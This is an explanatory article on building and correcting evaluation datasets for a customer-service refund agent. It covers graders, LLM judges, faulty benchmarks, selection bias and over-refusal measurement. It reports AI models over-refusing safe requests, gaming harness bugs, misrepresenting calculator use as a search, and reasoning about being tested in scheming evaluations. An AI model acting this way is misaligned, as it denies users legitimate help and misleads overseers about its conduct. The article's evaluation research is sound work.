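Anthropic generally prefers to grade what an agent produced rather than the steps it took, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't expect. But its example refund case also checks the steps. The agent has to verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most $100, send a confirmation, and finish within 10 turns.

Arize recommends measuring both, and Buleandra's experience shows why. Judged by final answers alone, a newer model appeared to beat its predecessor by nine points on a data analysis test. When he read the transcripts, he found that the newer model often limited how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a bug in the harness. Much of the gain disappeared once he fixed the bug.

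To decide what a pass/fail rule should check, the shop can ask whether it would object to how the agent handled a step even if the result were right. It would object to a refund without an identity check, even if the customer turned out to be genuine, so the grader checks that the agent verified the customer's identity. It has no reason to care whether the agent reads the policy before or after opening the customer's order, so the grader ignores the sequence of those steps. People can still read the rest of the agent's steps to find out why a case failed.

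A fixed expected outcome can occasionally penalise a good answer. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. Anthropic considers this the better solution, but an airline might disagree. If the shop's agent finds a loophole, the experts will have to decide whether the policy allows it, then change the case or the policy.

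### When the grader is a language model

The lamp case needs no judge, and according to hamel.dev, human labels are unnecessary when code can check a condition directly. In the headphones case, a judge could check the agent's explanation of its refusal, but the shop would first have to measure how often it misjudges such explanations.

hamel.dev recommends collecting 100 to 200 examples for each type of failure, with a trusted expert labelling each one pass or fail, and dividing them into three groups:

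- **Training (10–20%):** examples that may appear in the judge's prompt.
- **Development (40–45%):** examples on which the team compares the judge with the expert and revises the prompt.
- **Test (40–45%):** examples that the team leaves alone until it has finished revising.

These are examples for testing the judge, so the split is separate from any division of the cases that test the agent.

The team then calculates two rates. hamel.dev counts an error as the "positive" result, so the true positive rate is the share of bad replies that the judge catches. The true negative rate is the share of good replies that it passes. Suppose the shop labels 200 explanations and puts 80 of them in the test group, 40 bad and 40 good. If the judge catches 36 of the bad ones and passes 38 of the good ones, its true positive rate is 90% and its true negative rate is 95%. (These figures are invented too.)

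A judge can have high overall accuracy and still be useless. If only 8 of the 80 replies were bad, a judge that passed every reply would be right 90% of the time but catch none of the bad ones. This is why hamel.dev suggests 30 to 50 examples of each verdict in both the development and test groups.

The two rates also let the shop correct the judge's totals. If f is the true share of bad replies, the judge will flag a share q, made up of the bad replies it catches and the good ones it wrongly flags:

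q = TPR × f + (1 − TNR) × (1 − f)

Solving for f gives:

f = (q − (1 − TNR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

If the shop's judge flags 15% of replies, the corrected rate is (0.15 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about 12%. This assumes the judge makes mistakes as often on new replies as it did in the test. The test rates are also uncertain, because with only 40 bad examples, a measured catch rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate from about 77% to 96%.

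If the judge does badly, its instructions are a good place to look. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges agreed less with people when the judges lacked either the grading criteria or a reference answer, and that the criteria mattered more. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) tested judges on long research reports, using expert-written criteria. Adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement with people by one to three points out of 100. When a language model expanded the criteria instead, agreement fell by about 20 points. So the refund expert should write the criteria herself and keep them short.

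Anthropic also suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, so it doesn't have to guess. Arize warns that switching to a new judge model may change the scores even if the agent hasn't changed, so the team should repeat the validation after each switch.

### Pass/fail or partial credit

hamel.dev argues for pass/fail verdicts over ratings from 1 to 5. People disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and many choose the middle to avoid a hard decision. Anthropic wants partial credit for tasks with several parts. In its example, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is "meaningfully better" than one that fails immediately.

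Some evidence favours pass/fail. In *ResearchRubrics*, agreement between judges and people (measured by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1) was 0.72 to 0.76 when a criterion was either satisfied or not, and 0.53 to 0.57 when "partially satisfied" was also available. But the researchers produced the pass/fail verdicts by merging "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied", and part of the gain comes from removing disagreements between those two labels. *CQA-Eval* (2025), which studied answers to clinical questions, also found that a "partially agree" option added variability without adding value.

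Pass/fail grading may not always be more reliable than a finer scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and found that language models' grades agreed most closely with people's on the 0–5 scale. They didn't test pass/fail, but they cite earlier studies in which people rated text more consistently on fine-grained scales than on binary ones.

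Refund cases are better graded as pass/fail, because the customer either gets her money or doesn't. If an agent verifies her identity and finds the lamp order but then refuses the refund, it has completed most of the steps, but a score of 75% would misrepresent the result for her. Anthropic is still right that the developer needs to know which steps the agent completed.

hamel.dev's solution is to split the task into several pass/fail checks. The shop can record separately whether the agent verified the customer, paid on the right order, paid the right amount, and paid only once. The case passes only if all four checks pass, and the developer can see which one failed. Checks on tone can go in the same report without affecting the verdict. As one of Shankar and colleagues' participants put it, some criteria can fail, while for others "this must absolutely pass".

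### What broken cases cost

Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults in the evaluation. The grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After fixes and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic doesn't report how much the new harness contributed, so we can't attribute the whole 53-point gain to fixing broken cases.

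Broken cases can also reward the wrong behaviour. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can handle, found that some of its tasks told agents to reach a certain score while the grader required them to exceed it. The grader failed models that followed the instruction, so models that ignored it did better.

Even careful benchmarks can contain many faults. Every task in *Terminal-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on command-line work, has its own environment, a human-written solution and a set of tests. Yet version 2.1, released in May 2026, included repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks. Nine had broken because an online resource they relied on had changed. Eight gave too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests, including one where the instructions specified a query for one database system and the tests checked it for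 another.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports that the repairs raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points but left their ranking almost unchanged. This is somewhat reassuring for a team that only wants to compare two versions of its agent. But a team deciding whether its agent is good enough to release needs accurate scores, and a developer can still spend a week on a fault that exists only in the test.

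The broadest audit so far suggests that these problems are common. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major problems in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment.

The true rate could be lower, since people who checked 56 of the major problems fully confirmed 73% of them, or 91% counting partial matches. It could also be higher, since the auditor found only 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers had fixed in a separate test on Terminal-Bench. Even if a quarter of the reported problems were false alarms, nearly one task in five would have a serious fault.

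OpenAI's experience suggests that switching to another benchmark may not help. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because of the faulty tests, and recommended SWE-bench Pro. In July it estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken. An automated pipeline flagged 200 tasks, and human reviewers flagged 249. Some of the tests were too strict, and others were so loose that incomplete fixes could pass.

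### Why a case that never passes is suspect

A set built from failures is especially likely to contain faulty cases. An agent's answer can differ from the expected answer because either one is wrong, so selecting disagreements picks up both kinds of error. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimated that about 40% of the labels were wrong in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures that earlier image-recognition models had misclassified.

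Similarly, reviewers found material faults in 82 (59.4%) of the 138 SWE-bench problems that OpenAI chose because o3 struggled with them. Even if all the other problems were sound, those 82 would make up about 16% of the full set of 500.

Anthropic says that when a frontier model tries a task many times and never passes, the task is more often broken than too hard. In Terminal-Bench, for example, several tasks that no agent had solved became solvable after the repairs, and no task in version 2.1 remains unsolved.

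If all models fail a case, comparing them won't show whether the case is flawed. *Benchmark Factory* (2026), which uses agents to build coding benchmarks, makes this point about its own quality checks. Its engineers reviewed 58 verdicts and judged 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. All 5 wrong verdicts were fails on tasks whose descriptions left out details in the original solution.

The old agent's repeated failures on the lamp case are no reason to remove it. If several strong models also fail it in every trial, the shop should rerun the reference solutions, read the traces, and show the case to someone who hasn't seen it. If the reference solutions pass and the new reader agrees with the verdict, the case is probably just hard, and worth keeping.

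### From 90 failures to 60 cases

Suppose the shop considers all 90 of its failures worth testing and starts writing them up. 14 turn out to be duplicates, 6 were tool outages, and 10 never get an agreed verdict, which leaves 60 cases.

Two failures are duplicates if the customer wants the same thing, the same fact decides the answer, and the agent makes the same mistake. Keeping both would count one fault twice in the pass rate. The shop keeps the clearer trace and notes the number of duplicates in its record. The customer who had been travelling and the customer who had been ill are not duplicates, because an agent may reject one excuse and accept the other.

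In the six outages, the payment system returned an error and the agent told the customer to try again later. The customer had a bad experience, but the agent did nothing wrong. If the agent had claimed that the refund had gone through, it would have been at fault, and the shop would have kept the case.

The ten disputed failures are harder to give up. In one, the policy accepts only "unused" items, and the customer has switched a lamp on once to test it. The shop's two experts disagree on whether to refund it. The shop could let its senior expert decide, as hamel.dev suggests, but the agent has only the policy's wording, so failing it for a reading that one of the experts shares would be unfair. Experts who disagree about a refund sometimes agree that the agent should hand the customer to a person, which gives the case a clear verdict, but in these ten cases they disagree about that too.

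Leaving them out makes the set less ambiguous than the shop's real traffic, since customers will keep asking about lamps they have switched on once. The shop should send the ten to whoever writes the refund policy. If new wording settles the question, they can become cases in the next version.

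## Correcting for the fact that the cases were chosen because they failed

All 60 of the shop's cases come from conversations that went wrong, but many would pass if the shop reran them without changing anything. Scoring the current agent at 0 out of 60 and counting every later pass as progress would therefore overstate the improvement.

### Failures that were partly bad luck

Suppose the agent handles a certain request correctly nine times out of ten. A customer who gets one of the failures complains, and the session ends up in the dataset. When the shop reruns it, the agent will probably get it right. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If you pick results because they were unusually bad, the next ones tend to be better, because bad luck contributed to the first and may not recur.

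A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Let p be the agent's chance of passing a given request, which varies from one request to another. A request enters the set only if the agent fails it, which happens with probability 1 − p, so each request counts in proportion to 1 − p. The average pass rate on a rerun is then

E[p | one failure] = E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p]

where E means the average over all requests. This is zero only if the agent passes each request either always or never.

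For example, if p follows a Beta(9,1) distribution, with density 9p⁸ between 0 and 1, most requests have a high pass rate and a few have a low one. The average of p is 9/10 and the average of p² is 9/11, so the numerator is 9/10 − 9/11 = 9/110, the denominator is 1/10, and the fraction equals 9/11. An agent with this distribution would pass 90% of all requests and about 82% of reruns of its own captured failures.

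The shop already checks that the old agent still fails each case after editing, but this helps less than one might expect because, under the same distribution, requests that have failed twice still pass 75% of the time (9/12). The check does almost nothing if someone keeps rerunning a case until it fails.

Real agents won't follow this curve exactly, because some faults cause a failure on every run. For example, an agent that always counts the return window from the order date will refuse the desk lamp every time. So the shop has to measure its own baseline by running the unchanged agent ten times on each case. In the invented example, it gets these results.

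| Number of cases | Passes in ten trials | Total passes |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 |
| 16 | 9 | 144 |
| 60 | | 244 out of 600 |

The true baseline is 41%, and only gains above it count. If a developer rewrote the prompt to no effect and ran each case once, about 24 of the 60 would pass, and the developer might report having fixed 24 faults. If a new prompt passes 55% of trials, the improvement is 14 points. (Whether 14 points could be chance is a separate question, which needs a confidence interval.)

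The 16 cases in the table that nearly always pass have almost no room to improve, while the 24 that never pass probably contain most of the definite faults. But if the shop now singles out those 24, it is again selecting cases for their bad results. A case with a true pass rate of 25% has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row, so one or two of the 24 may have failed every trial by chance. It is safest to run fresh trials of the old agent alongside the new one every time.

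Another check is whether the agent fails on similar requests. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrains small language models using their failures in production. Before building any training data, the system writes new inputs aimed at each suspected weakness and tries them on the deployed model to confirm that the weakness is systematic. The shop could do this by hand for the lamp case, writing a few more requests from customers whose return is late counting from the order date but not from the delivery date.

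### Cases that defeat one model

Rerunning the baseline corrects for luck, but the cases still concentrate on the old agent's weaknesses. Suppose two models each mishandle 7% of the shop's requests, but not the same 7%. A set built from the first model's failures will contain all of that model's weak spots and few of the second's. The second model will score much higher, although both would serve customers equally well.

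Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem on an earlier generation of language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They took four public datasets and, for each of 18 models, removed the examples that were easy for that model. The remaining examples were harder for nearly all the models. On one dataset, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

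The filtering also hurt the chosen model most. Apart from the weakest models, which had no room to fall, models typically dropped several places in the ranking when the filter used their own base model, and none rose. The choice of filter also changed the rest of the ranking, partly because many models now scored close to chance. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not measuring the examples' difficulty with the model that chose them.

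Using several models to choose the cases reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages to test whether models can spot grammatical errors. A sentence qualified only if at least two models on a panel of five, each from a different company, got it wrong. To check whether this rule unfairly lowered the scores of those companies' models, the researchers left out one company's panel model at a time. For Meta, for example, they kept only the sentences that at least two of the other four panel models got wrong, rescored every model, and compared the change for Meta's models with the change for the rest.

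Meta's models gained 0.11 relative to the others, on a scale from −1 to 1 where guessing scores 0. DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07 each, Google's gained 0.02, and OpenAI's lost 0.01. The xAI model on the panel wasn't among those scored, so xAI's whole gain came from related models that had played no part in choosing the sentences. When a team upgrades to the next model from the same supplier, the new model may therefore share some of the old one's disadvantage.

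Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that the part of this bias that comes from a model helping to choose the questions can lower that model's score but never raise it. Suppose a benchmark keeps a question when fewer than half of a panel of models solve it. One member's answer matters only when the others are so evenly split that it decides the outcome. In that case, the benchmark drops the question if the member solves it and keeps it if the member fails. So the member never scores higher than it would have if an outside model had taken its place on the panel, provided the answers used to choose the questions are also the ones scored.

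On a coding benchmark, the penalty shrank as the panel grew. Members of randomly drawn panels lost 4.07 percentage points when the panel had 8 models and 0.39 when it had 96. About a third of the penalty remained when the models answered the same tasks in a different prompt format. When four of the eight models on a panel came from one line, the other models in that line lost about 0.66 points, a small but detectable amount.

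Every case in the shop's set is a known failure of its current model, which matters most if the shop wants to compare that model with a competitor's. A fairer approach is to run both models on the same random sample of requests, in a test environment, and add each model's failures to the set. If the shop can afford it, a third model's failures would add cases that came from neither of the models being compared. Each record should name the model that failed, so that anyone can check whether one model scores higher only on cases the other failed.

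### Why past failures don't predict future rates

Selection can also make a capable system look incapable. On M-GATE's selected sentences, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.36 and GPT-5.4 scored −0.16, which is worse than guessing. On 541 sentences left out of the benchmark, they scored 0.94 and 0.68. Burkert and colleagues included only sentences that at most one panel model got wrong in this second group, so it was easier than a random sample, but the gap is still very large. The shop's 41% also doesn't measure how often its customers get the right answer.

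OpenAI has tested directly how well past failures predict future behaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that works as follows:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, keeping everything up to each message and deleting what came after.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
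3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count the known kinds with language-model judges, and use each rate as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same judges on real traffic and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers made the GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the outcomes, and the earlier ones in hindsight.

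They compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. This set is close to a golden dataset built from failures. For each of nine kinds of disallowed content, they checked whether each method correctly predicted if it would become more or less common with the next release.

| Changes counted | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
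|---|---|---|
| Rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| The same, leaving out extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All changes, however small | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

The headline result is 92% against 54%. But three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where the prompts produced no failures from any model and so couldn't predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, the result is 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10, and ten is too few to conclude much. The extremism misses are still informative because they show that a fixed set of old failures becomes useless for tracking a problem once every model passes it.

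The simulation's estimates of actual rates were less reliable. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5×, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 6.7 or 15. The worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

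Most of the large errors arose because the simulated environment, including its tools, differed from the real one. Williams and colleagues estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5× with a perfect copy of the real environment.

Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model requires no simulation, and it was about as accurate on average as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories, but it did better when rates changed more, winning in 8 of the 11 categories where they changed by at least 1.5×. So if the shop makes a small change to its prompt, last month's 7% failure rate is a reasonable guess for next month. It has more reason to run a simulation if it switches to a new model.

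To do so, the shop needs a random sample of traffic kept separate from the golden dataset. Before a release, it can replay a few hundred recent sessions with the new agent, cutting each one short as it did the lamp conversation, and have the expert read the results. The sessions should be recent because Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next.

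Replaying an agent's sessions is harder than replaying a chat, because the new agent may call a tool the old one didn't. OpenAI had a language model simulate the tools in 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions. When that model had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool results and read-only network services, another model could barely distinguish the simulated sessions from real ones. For the shop agent, the kind of test database the shop already builds for its cases should be enough.

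A shop that hasn't launched has no sessions to replay, and public conversations are a poor substitute if it is building an agent. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were within about 3× of the real rates on average, but the errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of failure most connected with agents.

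### When a test looks like a test

A test may also mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify a large number of sessions as real use or evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real sessions and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 99% to 100% of sessions from traditional tests. Most of the giveaways were in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

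Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the models' written reasoning. In real traffic, 0.12% of sessions contained reasoning about how somebody might be overseeing or scoring the model. In two groups of tests designed to detect scheming or cheating, the shares were 62% and 76%.

Cases made from real failures have an advantage in looking real, because a real customer wrote the message. The shop can lose that advantage while editing, for instance by naming the customer "Test User", numbering the order 00001, or leaving only two orders in the database. It could check by mixing its cases with real sessions and asking a language model to identify the tests. If the model labels the shop's cases as tests far more often than the real sessions, its explanations may show what to change.

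### Where selected cases work better

Sampling traffic at random is a poor way to study rare faults. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. So OpenAI still uses adversarial tests and targeted evaluations for rare, severe risks.

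The shop has the same problem on a smaller scale. If its agent skips the identity check in one in 2,000 sessions, a random sample of 400 sessions has only about an 18% chance of including an example. The golden dataset already contains such cases, and the shop can run them before every release.

### Adding cases that pass

A set made only of failures also can't serve as a regression suite. A developer who makes the agent approve more refunds, so that it stops refusing valid ones, may not notice that it now also approves requests it used to refuse correctly. The shop therefore needs to add cases that the current agent passes.

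In *Pioneer Agent*, Atreja and colleagues build a "regression set" of inputs that the model got right, spread across the kinds of label the model has to produce. They make this set 30% to 100% as large as the set of failures. In one example, they had 198 passing cases and 453 failures, or 44%. They don't compare different sizes, so the range is a rule of thumb for how many passing cases to include.

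In the invented example, the shop adds 50 passing cases to its 60 failures. That is 83% of the number of failures, which is within that range. The agent correctly granted the customer's request in 25 of the passing cases and correctly refused it in the other 25. The shop chooses them from the 372 random sessions in which the expert found no fault, so that they cover different products, amounts and reasons for returning. Each passing case needs the same write-up as a failure, including a pass rule and a reference solution.

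Atreja and colleagues reject a retrained model if it fails more than two cases that the old one passed. They prefer a fixed number to a percentage, because a percentage would allow more of these failures as the set grew. For the shop agent, though, a limit of two would cause false alarms. If each of the 50 cases has a true pass rate of 95%, an unchanged agent would fail three or more of them in nearly half of all single runs.

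This is regression to the mean in the other direction, since some of these sessions went well partly by luck. As with the failures, the shop runs the unchanged agent ten times on each of the 50 cases and compares any new version with that baseline. A case that passed all ten trials and now fails most of them is worth investigating, but one that drops from ten passes to nine probably isn't.

The shop should report the two groups separately. If the unchanged agent passed all 50 of the added cases, the pass rate for the full set of 110 would be 68%, and another 50 such cases would raise it to 78% without any improvement in the agent.

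## Balancing cases where the system should act against cases where it should refuse

To keep Claude from searching the web for almost everything, Anthropic tested it both on questions that need a search, such as what the weather is like, and on questions it should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. The team still needed many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests to get the balance right.

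The shop agent can also err in two ways, by paying a refund the policy rules out or by refusing one the customer is owed. The 50 passing cases the shop added are already split evenly between refunds to pay and refunds to refuse, but the 60 failures are skewed toward whichever error the agent made more often, so the shop still has to balance them.

### Writing twins

A simple way to do this is to write a twin for every failure. A twin is a copy of the case with one fact changed so that the right behaviour reverses. If the original is a should-do case, the twin is a should-refuse case, which passes only if the agent declines the request or the part of it that the policy forbids. Here are three invented examples.

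| Fact changed | Original | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase date | The headphones customer has been travelling, and her return window has closed: refuse | She sends the same message, but she bought the headphones later and the window is still open: refund |
| Account owner | A customer asks for a refund on an order from her own account: refund | She makes the same request, but the order belongs to someone else's account: refuse |
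| Purpose | A customer wants a second copy of an invoice because she lost the first: send it | She wants the second copy so that she can claim the expense twice: refuse |

Suppose the shop had instead balanced the headphones case with an unrelated one, such as a customer returning a toaster after three days without offering an excuse. An agent that refuses everyone who offers an excuse would get both cases right without checking any dates. It would fail the headphones twin, where the customer gives the same excuse but is due a refund. The twin would also show whether the developer's instruction that travel is no excuse had made the agent refuse travellers whose returns are on time.

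Twins are most informative when the shop compares the agent's answers to both cases in a pair. The lamp customer asked for her refund on day 27 of the 30-day window after delivery. In the twin, the lamp arrives six days earlier, so she asks on day 33 and the agent should refuse. The old agent counts from the order date and refuses both times. It passes the twin for the wrong reason, and the shop can see from the pair that the delivery date had no effect on its answer.

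The shop should therefore measure the pass rate on each side and also count how many of its 60 pairs the agent gets entirely right. An agent that ignores the deciding fact and always gives the same answer scores zero on this count.

With the twins, the set has 170 cases, 85 where the system should give a refund and 85 where it should refuse. Each of the 60 failures has a twin on the opposite side, so these pairs put 60 cases on each side. The correct refunds and correct refusals add 25 more to each.

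Some twins take more work than the table suggests. Changing the purchase date means changing the delivery date too, and the customer's story must still be possible. For example, someone who bought headphones two weeks ago can't have been travelling with them unopened for two months. Twins that differ in the customer's purpose are even harder to write, because a refund policy may not mention purposes. Each twin needs the same full write-up as any other case.

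A twin is also likely to be easier than its original, which the shop chose because the agent had failed it. The shop should run the unchanged agent on the twins to get a baseline, as it did for the other cases.

A language model can draft twins, but the shop should be careful about which drafts it keeps. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), GPT-4o-mini drafted requests that a model should refuse, each paired with a minimally edited control that a model should answer. The researchers kept only the 213 sets of four prompts on which all six models they were studying refused and answered as intended. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) used a similar filter, keeping harmful prompts that a safety-trained model refused and its base model answered. Such filters make sense for studying how refusal works inside a model, but if the shop used one, it would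 throw away every twin that its agent gets wrong.

A paraphrase is the opposite of a twin because it changes the wording but not the right answer. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that most tests of unnecessary refusal score each prompt separately, so they can't show whether a small rewording would flip the answer. The shop could write the lamp request in three more ways and check that the agent pays each time. This would be useful for a few cases where the agent's answers vary from trial to trial, but it isn't necessary for all 170.

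### Public tests of false refusals

A refusal on a should-do case is a false refusal, or over-refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is an early test for it. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten kinds of resemblance, such as words with two meanings or questions about violence in video games. It also has 200 unsafe prompts made by minimally editing safe ones, for example by changing killing a Python process to killing a person. The unsafe prompts are needed because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones alone.

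In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It wouldn't say where to buy a can of coke. Röttger and colleagues concluded that models were reacting to particular words rather than the meaning of the sentence. Models have changed a great deal since then, but researchers still use the test.

Later tests added context. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) includes one set of 340 safe and 240 unsafe single prompts, and a second set of 30 scenarios with 20 prompts each. In the second set, the scenario makes the request safe, for example because the conversation is about a game. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused only 3.9% of the safe single prompts, but in the scenarios it fully complied only a little over 60% of the time on average. The scenario prompts are harder because they would often be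 unsafe on their own, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of a longer conversation. Still, the shop's customers often explain themselves over several messages, and the agent has to use what they said earlier.

Two recent experiments show that testing only safe prompts or only unsafe ones can be misleading. *PsychoSafe* (2026) trained a Qwen model to word its refusals with more psychological care. After training, the model refused 3.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, fewer than before, but its refusal rate on unsafe prompts also fell, from 59% to 17%.

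López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Safety for Whom?*. They trained a different Qwen model to refuse requests for political manipulation. Its average share of unsafe responses on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but it also refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%.

None of these tests covers the shop's refund policy, and the requests a system should refuse depend on the product. López-Ávila and colleagues point out that a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant may need to refuse different requests about the same election. When *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured both kinds of error in 21 models, the conclusions also varied substantially with the benchmark and the judge.

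### Better discrimination or just more refusals

Suppose a developer adds a line to the shop agent's prompt telling it to refuse whenever it is in doubt. In this invented example, refusals rise from 80% to 93% on the should-refuse cases, but also from 10% to 26% on the should-do cases. Anyone who looks only at the should-refuse cases will see a 13-point gain and miss the increase in wrong refusals.

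Signal detection theory offers a way to tell whether the agent has become better at distinguishing the two kinds of request or merely refuses more readily. It starts from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of should-refuse cases that the agent refuses, and the false alarm rate, FA, is the share of should-do cases that it refuses. Two formulas combine them:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] / 2

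The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1.

The formulas assume that every request gets a suspicion score. The scores of valid requests form one bell curve, and those of invalid requests form another, equally wide but further to the right. The distance between the two peaks is d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well the agent can tell valid requests from invalid ones. The agent refuses every request that scores above some threshold, and c is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means the agent is reluctant to refuse, and a negative c means it refuses readily.

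| | H | FA | z(H) | z(FA) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 10% | 0.84 | −1.28 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| After | 93% | 26% | 1.48 | −0.64 | 2.12 | −0.42 |

The agent is no better at telling valid refunds from invalid ones, since d′ is still 2.12. The new line only moved the threshold. If H had risen to 93% while FA stayed at 10%, d′ would have gone up to 2.76, and the developer could have claimed a real improvement.

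H and FA count only refusals, but an agent can also fail a should-do case by acting wrongly, such as refunding the wrong amount. The shop therefore has to record what the agent did as well as whether it passed. Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, the usual correction is to add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of cases. An agent that refused all 85 should-refuse cases would then get an H of 85.5/86, or 99.4%.

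Real prompts seem to behave much like the invented one. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 models with eight families of system prompt. One family told the model to prioritize answering, another to prioritize refusing unsafe requests, and others to ask for clarification or rely on evidence. The safe and unsafe requests came from XSTest and HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

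All 13 models refused more readily under the refusal prompts than under the answering prompts. The average criterion (c) was 0.30 under the refusal prompts and 0.55 under the answering prompts. Discrimination (d′) changed less, and not in the same direction for every model. It averaged 2.46 under the answering prompts and 2.25 under the evidence prompts. After accounting for differences between models and levels of detail, prompt family explained about 29% of the remaining variation in c and 8% in d′.

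More detailed instructions had a similar effect. Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote each prompt in a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version with instructions for uncertain cases. Between the vague version and the most detailed one, c fell from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ barely changed (2.36 to 2.41, which could easily be chance). An older result fits this pattern. When Röttger and colleagues added a safety prompt to a Mistral model in 2023, the model complied with fewer unsafe requests, but its full and partial refusals of safe ones rose from 1.6% to 18.8%.

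The evidence for the strongest models is thin. Ten open-weight models answered 850 requests under each prompt, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30 because of cost. The 28 requests that all 13 models shared included 8 unsafe ones, so changing the answer to one unsafe request would move H by 12.5 points under any one prompt. The main result held when Gupta and Tanwisuth limited every model to those 28, but the sample is too small to show that Gemini, with a d′ of 4.08, discriminates better than GPT-6 Astra, with 3.14.

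The study also didn't cover agents that use tools, and its prompts set priorities without supplying any facts about the requests. A shop can also give its agent the rule it had been getting wrong, which is to count the 30 days from delivery. That will likely raise d′, while just telling the agent to be careful with refunds probably won't.

Changes to training can also improve discrimination. López-Ávila and colleagues added pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same political topics to their training data, then tested the model on 1,539 new pairs. False refusals of harmless requests fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while correct refusals of harmful ones fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. By the formulas above, d′ rose from 1.84 to 2.89. The training sets weren't perfectly matched in other respects, so the added pairs may not explain all of the improvement.

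Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced some false refusals to stock apologies in the training data. A Llama model trained on refusals that opened with a sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" fully answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts. When they removed the apologies and kept the explanations, the figure rose to 71%. The model still answered only 2% of the harmful prompts on one test, but on another the share rose from 2% to 6%. Leaving out the apologies also helped when the examples were in the prompt instead of the training data. If the shop's prompt contains sample refusals, it may be worth rewriting them to give the specific reason, such as the date the window closed.

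### Base rates and costs

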